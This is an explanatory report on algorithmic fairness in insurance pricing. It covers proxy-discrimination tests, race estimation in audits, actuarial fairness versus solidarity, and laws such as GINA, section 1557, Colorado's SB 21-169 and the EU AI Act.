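If an insurer has data on the protected trait, it can test for proxies by fitting its model with and without that trait. When the model leaves out group membership, living in North adds $600 to the predicted cost. Adding group membership reduces that effect to zero, so the whole $600 was a proxy effect. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) traces this test to a 2007 Federal Trade Commission investigation into whether credit scores in car insurance stood in for race or neighbourhood income. Colorado's insurance regulator used the same logic in a 2023 draft rule.

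Not every suspected proxy is one. A 2017 study by Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum, which Prince and Schwarcz cite, found that credit scores did not act as a proxy for income in one car insurer's data, though critics have long said they do.

An easier test is to check how well the insurer's variables predict the trait. This gives weaker evidence, because the variables may reveal someone's race even if the model doesn't use them as a proxy for race.

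Both tests require data on people's race. Insurers that have no record of it can estimate it from names and addresses, a practice that spread from fairness tests in lending. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines what happens when an auditor uses these estimates in a regression as if they were people's actual race.

Guessing people's groups can make the measured gap too small or too large. The true gap between the two groups' average premiums in the example is $360. If a tool guesses from names and is right for 80 percent of people in each group, whichever district they live in, the auditor will measure a gap of only $216, because each guessed group contains some members of the other. If the tool instead assigns everyone in North to the high-cost group and everyone in South to the low-cost group, it is also right 80 percent of the time, but the measured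 gap is $600. The test for proxies is then impossible, because guessed group and district are the same variable and a regression cannot separate their effects.

Using probabilities sometimes helps. If the auditor counts each resident of North as 80 percent a member of the high-cost group, the measured gap is the correct $360. This works here because everyone in a district pays the same price. If the insurer charged the two groups differently within North, an estimate based only on addresses would miss the difference. Auditors can measure the error by asking a sample of customers their race and comparing the answers with the guesses.

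### Actuarial fairness and solidarity

These methods assume that society has already decided which traits an insurer may not charge for. People disagree about that because they disagree about what insurance is for. Some favor actuarial fairness, in which each person pays for the risk they bring, while others favor solidarity, in which the healthy help pay for the sick.

The argument became heated during the AIDS epidemic, when many American insurers refused applicants with HIV. *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic* (Daniels, 1990) describes how two defenders of the industry, Clifford and Iuculano, argued that insurers had a responsibility to base premiums on each policyholder's risk. They thought that insuring high-risk people at ordinary premiums would be unfair to everyone else, who would have to pay more.

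The best case for actuarial fairness is compatible with helping the sick through taxes, which can also take account of what everyone earns. If healthy people have expected costs of $1,000 and sick people $2,000, a single premium of $1,500 charges every healthy person $500 more than their expected cost, including a cleaner on a low wage, and every sick person $500 less, including a millionaire. Risk-based prices may even share the benefits of insurance more equally. Suppose people will pay 20 percent more than their expected costs to avoid uncertainty, so the healthy would pay up to $1,200 and the sick up to $2,400. If each pays their own expected cost, the healthy gain $200 and the sick $400. At $1,500, the healthy lose $300 and the sick gain $900.

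That calculation starts after some people have already had the bad luck to be ill, and it counts only what they gain from buying a policy. The argument for using taxes instead is stronger, but it depends on the government actually providing the help. Without that help, risk-based pricing leaves sick people to pay the cost themselves.

Daniels replies to the insurers that an accurate premium is not necessarily a fair one. He argues that to infer fairness from accuracy, they have to assume that people are entitled to profit from any difference between them, including a lower risk of disease. Few people accept that assumption for race or sex. An employer is not permitted to pay women less just because the market would allow it, and Daniels sees no obvious reason to treat good health differently.

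People also have a self-interested reason to support solidarity. If they had to choose the rules before knowing whether they would be born healthy or sick, most would prefer a guaranteed premium of $1,500 to an even chance of paying $1,000 or $2,000, for the same reason that they want protection from reclassification risk later in life. Daniels describes a similar approach by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they knew nothing about their own traits.

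Stone (2008) points out in *Protect the Sick* that most other countries call health insurance "sickness insurance" and use it to cover sick people, while American insurers try to avoid them. In an earlier article, quoted by Jost (2012) in *A Mutual Aid Society?*, she called mutual aid in the face of sickness "the essence of community". Some supporters of solidarity would still charge people more for risks they could have avoided, as the ACA allows insurers to do for tobacco use.

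A society can also choose a point between the two principles, which *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) treats as ends of a continuum. Halfway between them, the healthy would pay $1,250 and the sick $1,750. The case for going further towards solidarity seems stronger for health insurance than for most other kinds, because people need medical care and rarely choose their illnesses. However, something still has to keep healthy people in the pool.

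### Disability and genes

An insurer can average over race and still charge more for diabetes, because the two are separate traits. But a gene or disability may be both the protected trait and the reason someone's care costs more.

A child of someone with Huntington's disease has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the gene. If an insurer is barred from using genetic tests but may ask about family history, it can charge every such child for half the risk, including those who don't carry the gene. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) notes that the US law on genetic discrimination therefore defines genetic information to include family history and the use of genetic counselling. The discrimination-free price would also remove the effect of any other variable that predicts cost only through its correlation with the gene.

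The formula can fail for disability. Suppose the law protects disability but lets insurers consider medical equipment. Everyone who permanently uses a wheelchair is disabled, so the insurer has no data on what a non-disabled person with the same record would cost and can't calculate the average. Lindholm and colleagues found the same problem with an insurer that asks about education, because no man has a degree from a women's college. Their simplest solution is to drop the variable. For a disabled person, that could mean dropping most of the medical record, which would come close to community rating.

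Defenders of actuarial fairness can reasonably argue that charging disabled people the average premium is a subsidy rather than a correction to a mistaken price, because wheelchairs and personal care cost money. They can also argue that someone who learns they carry a dangerous gene could buy a large life insurance policy at the ordinary price, leaving other customers to pay for it. This problem is smaller in health insurance, particularly where everyone has to join, because a policy pays only for care that someone needs.

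Supporters of solidarity reply that the subsidy is the purpose of the rule. A person who pays more because of a disability is in the same position whether the insurer asked about it or inferred it from their shopping. Prince and Schwarcz make this argument about proxies in general, since laws against using accurate predictors exist mainly to prevent certain outcomes. Fear of a higher premium can also keep people from taking a genetic test that could help them prevent cancer, and an insurer's promise not to look at the result will not reassure them if the insurer can guess it.

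## What do the laws require of insurers' predictions?

Some laws forbid insurers to use certain facts about a person, such as the result of a genetic test. Others regulate how insurers build and check their models, or forbid certain results however the insurer reached them. Rules about which facts insurers may use are the easiest to enforce, because a regulator can read the list of variables in a formula. The ACA's limits on what may affect a premium are rules of this kind.

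Such rules would have missed three problems described earlier. The cost-based score that ranked Black patients too low for extra care did not use race. Insurers that put every HIV drug on an expensive tier did not need to ask anyone about HIV. An insurer can charge a high-cost group more by setting a higher price for the district where its members live, without knowing who they are.

### Genetic information

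The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) of 2008 forbids American health insurers to use genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge. Insurers may not ask for it before someone enrols or buy it for underwriting. Genetic information includes a person's own test results, relatives' test results and illnesses, and any use of genetic counselling. The ban applies to ordinary individual policies, employers' plans and Medigap.

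GINA does not protect someone who is already ill. If a worker at a large firm carries the gene for Huntington's disease, an insurer cannot consider the gene when it quotes the firm a price. Once she develops symptoms, the insurer can consider her illness, but it cannot treat that illness as evidence about her children's risk if they are on the same plan.

GINA also doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. A woman with a BRCA variant can get health insurance at the ordinary price, but every company may refuse to sell her a long-term care policy. Florida extended these protections to all three kinds of insurance in 2020, but most states have not. GINA's rule for individual policies probably doesn't cover short-term plans either, because federal law does not treat them as individual health insurance.

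A ban on using particular facts works best when insurers would have to ask customers for them. The effect of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) is less clear when a model infers that a customer carries a gene from their visits to a support group's website, because the act doesn't list browsing history as genetic information. The best-known case under the act, in 2015, involved an employer that had tested two workers' DNA. The lack of prominent cases against health insurers may mean that they obey the law, or that customers can't tell when an insurer breaks it.

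### Sex and the Test-Achats ruling

Insurers in the European Union, including private health insurers, have had to ignore sex when pricing new policies since 21 December 2012. A 2004 directive had already set out this rule, but it let countries make an exception where accurate data showed that sex strongly affected risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exception, and the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2011. The court reasoned that an exception with no end date would let countries put off equal treatment forever.

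German private insurers had charged women more than men. Suppose women cost an insurer an average of 3,000 euros a year and men 2,000. If equal numbers buy the policy, the insurer can cover its costs by charging everyone 2,500 euros. But that price is a better deal for women than for men, and if women become 60 percent of customers, the insurer must charge 2,600 euros to cover its costs.

Huang and Salm (2020) found signs of such a shift in Germany, where people with high enough incomes can choose between public and private insurance. After the ban, women became more likely, relative to men, to switch from public to private insurance. Since women cost more on average, this raised private insurers' average cost per customer and lowered the public system's average cost per member. The ban had no measurable effect on switches from private to public insurance.

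Some car insurers may have turned to proxies for sex. McDonald (2015) studied British quotes and found signs that insurers had raised prices for young drivers in mostly male occupations relative to those in mostly female ones. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling allow insurers to use a variable that is correlated with sex if it is a risk factor in its own right. For example, they let insurers price car insurance by engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars.

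By that standard, using the district in the earlier example would be unlawful if the two groups were men and women, because the district predicts nothing once the insurer accounts for sex. A regulator would have to test the model to discover this. European insurers can at least run the test, because the guidelines let them keep recording customers' sex to calculate reserves and monitor their prices.

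### Section 1557 and tools for patient care

Section 1557 of the ACA forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports decisions about care, from a paper chart to an AI model. Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use a protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate.

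The cost-based score would probably fall under this rule, since the hospital used it to choose patients for care. The hospital would have missed the score if it had searched only for tools that use race. But the score used age and sex, which would have been enough to trigger the duty to reduce the risk of discrimination. The hospital could still have missed the racial bias, because the rule does not specify which outcome to test, and comparing predicted with actual costs would have revealed almost none.

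An insurer's pricing model supports no decision about care, so it falls under the rule's separate part on insurance rather than the provision on tools. Fierce Healthcare's *Patients gain protections against discrimination* explains that insurers may not deny, cancel, limit or refuse to renew coverage because of a protected trait. That part also bans discriminatory marketing and plan design. The 2024 rule applies to a health insurer only if it receives federal money, but then generally covers all of its business. A company that sells subsidised Marketplace plans could therefore face a claim of sex discrimination if it charges women more for a short-term plan.

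The part on plan design best fits the HIV drug lists, because the law counts HIV as a disability. CMS added in 2022 that it would presume discrimination if a plan in the individual or small-employer market put all or most of the drugs for a condition on a high-cost tier without a clinical reason.

Regulators have acted against such lists. In 2014, two advocacy groups complained to HHS about four Florida insurers that had put HIV drugs, including generics, on their most expensive tier. Florida's insurance regulator negotiated with the companies, and Cigna agreed to limit patients' charges for several of the drugs to $200 a month. The regulator could do this without examining a model or proving intent, because the drug lists were public.

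### The federal retreat from disparate impact

A practice has a disparate impact if it applies the same rule to everyone but harms a protected group more, without a good enough reason. If nobody meant to discriminate, anyone challenging the cost-based score or the price by district would have to argue disparate impact.

Such challenges have become harder. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate-impact cases a low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules on race discrimination by recipients of its funding. Patients have little chance of bringing these cases themselves. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under the main civil rights law on federally funded programmes, and section 1557 uses that law's enforcement provisions for race.

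For disability, what the law requires can depend on where the patient lives. In 2019 a federal appeals court covering Tennessee rejected a claim by a man with HIV whose insurer made him get his drugs by mail or from certain pharmacies. The court held that the disability law behind section 1557 does not ban disparate impact. A year later, a federal appeals court on the West Coast let patients with HIV pursue a similar case against the pharmacy company CVS, because the policy might deny them meaningful access to their drug benefit.

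A federal court struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but HHS (2026) confirmed in a June notice that the other provisions remain in force. HHS (2026) also said in a press release that section 1557's "core protections" remain in force. The duty to check tools therefore still applies in law. But HHS has not penalised an insurer or hospital for a biased tool in any well-known case, and it seems unlikely to start while it is under orders to neglect disparate impact.

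### Colorado's rules on outside data

Colorado has gone further than any federal agency in telling insurers to look for bias. Its 2021 law, SB 21-169, forbids unfair discrimination in any insurance practice. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), the protected traits include race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity and disability. The law also lets the state's insurance commissioner make rules for algorithms and for customer data that insurers get from outside sources.

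Under the law, the use of such data or a model is unfair if three things are true:

- it correlates with a protected trait
- it leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group
- the negative outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including the insurer's losses and costs

The last condition could permit an accurate proxy. In the example with two districts, each premium matches its district's costs, so the insurer could argue that its losses justify the full gap between the groups. A regulator could reply that the district itself adds nothing to anyone's costs. The wording does not make clear who is right.

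The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the state's rules from life insurance to car insurance and health plans in October 2025. A health insurer that uses outside data such as credit scores, shopping habits or education must list every source and model, have its board or a board committee oversee their use, monitor the models for changes in performance, and give people enough information to challenge a decision. It remains responsible for models it buys from vendors. When such a model informs a decision to refuse or change a request for care, a clinician must take final responsibility.

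Health insurers that use this data had to send the state a report by 1 July 2026 and must send another every year. An officer must confirm in writing that the company complies, or the company must submit a plan to fix the problem. Penalties can include fines and the loss of a licence.

The regulation has two large gaps. It requires insurers to look only for racial discrimination, although the law protects many other traits. For health plans, it excludes medical records from its definition of outside data. The cost-based score relied on insurance claims, so the regulation probably wouldn't cover a similar score that an insurer built from its own claims, though the law's general ban would. The regulation wouldn't cover the HIV drug lists either, since an insurer can write such a list without any data about its customers.

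### A testing rule without a test

The regulation requires insurers to correct any discrimination they find through the state's statistical tests, but the state has not yet set those tests. In 2023 it published a draft for life insurers, which Troutman Pepper (2023) describes. Insurers would have estimated each applicant's race from name and location, then checked whether approvals and prices differed between groups. If they found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5 percent in price, they would have had to test the outside data further.

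Colorado never finished the draft. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the regulator reissued its guidance on 10 June 2026, three weeks before the first full reports from health insurers were due. Insurers do not have to describe any statistical tests in those reports until the state adopts rules for their type of insurance. For now, an insurer can therefore meet the reporting rules by keeping good records, without measuring whether Black customers fare worse.

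Insurers object that they have no data on race and that estimating it leads to mistakes. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) notes the objection that the error rate is significant. These errors can distort the measured gap between groups, though a survey of customers can show by how much. It would also be less risky to use the estimates as a first check that leads to a closer look than as grounds for a fine.

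### The insurance commissioners' guidance

Other states have mostly relied on guidance from the NAIC, the national association of insurance commissioners. Under its model bulletin of December 2023, each insurer should have a written programme for its use of AI. The programme should make someone accountable for it and include tests for errors and bias and checks on vendors. The bulletin also lists documents that regulators may request. Many states have issued the bulletin, but it creates no new legal duties. As InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* explains, it is neither a model law nor a regulation, and under it insurers are to follow existing laws when they use AI.

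NAIC has since worked on a standard set of questions for examiners, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. According to NAIC (2026), 12 states began testing it in March. Some added it to examinations already planned, while others sent it to companies as a separate questionnaire. The commissioners aimed to adopt a final version at their autumn meeting, but NAIC cannot force any state to use it.

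Regulators could learn more by asking insurers good questions than by reading their written policies. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the commissioners in August that companies asked about oversight most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. He had heard this mostly in conversation and had seen little documentation. He suggested asking for an example of a person challenging a model's result, changing it or stopping the process.

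The supplement might have led an examiner to the cost-based score if the insurer had listed it and the examiner had asked what it predicted and what staff used it for. An examiner using the supplement would be less likely to find a proxy in a price, because that takes a statistical test. Connecticut may soon require more. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reports that the state's proposal would require insurers to test AI on an ongoing basis and be able to halt its unauthorised actions.

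Insurers have resisted both the supplement and any binding law. In NAIC's *Combined Comments AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, they called one part of an earlier draft overly burdensome and asked for separate questions about consumers and about a company's finances. Life insurers wanted to leave out algorithms that do not make decisions on their own. The regulators refused, according to NAIC (2026), because such algorithms still influence people's decisions. That seems right, since doctors corrected little of the bias in the cost-based score.

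Trade groups also object that the rules duplicate existing law. In the *Joint Industry Letter on NCOIL AI Model Law* (2025), they asked an organisation of state legislators to name the specific risks that current laws do not cover. They also questioned whether to regulate the use of AI itself, rather than a harmful outcome that no law yet addresses.

The trade groups have a good case on the HIV drug lists, because existing law was enough once someone complained. Their case is weaker on the cost-based score, because patients could not complain about a ranking they never saw, and the manufacturer confirmed the bias only after outside researchers had found it. A ban on discrimination does little about harm that nobody measures. Measuring it need not be expensive, since the manufacturer could repeat the researchers' analysis on its national data.

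### Can the federal government override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI regulations in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Six months later, Levy (2026) found in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that states were increasingly passing AI regulations while Congress had stalled.

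Congress could override state rules. In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI, according to Rozen and Shepardson (2026), in *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*. The ban would last three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Colorado's regulation might survive such a law because it deals with how insurers use models rather than how developers build them.

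The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 also gives state insurance regulation unusual protection. Under the Act, a general federal law does not displace that regulation unless it specifically concerns insurance. Congress can pass a law that specifically covers insurance, but a broad ban on state AI rules might leave state insurance rules in place. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections, though a federal standard could follow.

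An older federal law, passed in 1974, matters more for many patients because it keeps states from regulating health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves. State insurance rules on AI therefore do not bind those plans directly, just as most do not bind Medicare Advantage plans.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems for "risk assessment and pricing" of individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. It gives insurers until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

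From that date, whoever builds such a system must examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The builder must also manage the system's risks, document how it works, test its accuracy, and design it to log its operation and allow human oversight. An insurer that develops its own pricing model counts as the builder.

An insurer that uses a system must have trained staff oversee it and must tell customers when it helps make decisions about them. Before first using the system, the insurer must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights, including which groups it might harm. Someone significantly disadvantaged by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Fines for breaking these rules can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

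These duties make a German private insurer more likely to find a proxy for sex in its surcharges, because it would have to look for one. But the act sets no limit on differences between groups and no standard test, so two insurers could examine similar models and reach opposite conclusions. The act applies to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the rules take effect. It is also not settled how far the act's definition of AI covers the simpler statistical formulas that many insurers use.

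A score used only to decide who gets a nurse may fall outside "risk assessment and pricing", so the act might not cover the problem at the American hospital. A drug list is not an AI system, so the act would not apply to it.

European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health, which can stop an insurer from testing its model on the groups most at risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments to the act extend the legal basis for using such data to detect bias. But companies still have to obtain the data, and many European countries collect little on ethnicity.

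Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, objected to the delay. He told Euronews (2025) that people could pay higher premiums "based on predicted health status" without knowing or agreeing. The European Commission replied that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. Both points have some merit, since insurers cannot easily follow standards that do not exist, but customers go without the protection in the meantime.

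### EIOPA's opinion and the law until 2027

In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance regulators, published an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. For a health insurer, these could include software that handles claims, detects fraud or chooses members for a care programme. EIOPA expects insurers to treat customers fairly, check data for bias, keep records, explain results and have people oversee the system, with stricter controls where a mistake would do more harm.

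The opinion is therefore more relevant to a biased care ranking than the act is. It asks insurers to look for unfair results in a system that the act may not regulate. But it is addressed to national regulators and creates no new duties, so its effect depends on whether they follow it. EIOPA plans to review the regulators' practice after two years.

Health insurance pricing will face the strictest rules from December 2027, but until then neither those rules nor the opinion covers it. Older laws still apply, including the ban on sex-based premiums, a 2000 directive against race discrimination, and EU privacy law, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit score could itself count as such a decision if a lender relied on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to an insurer that buys a health score from a vendor and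 follows it almost automatically.
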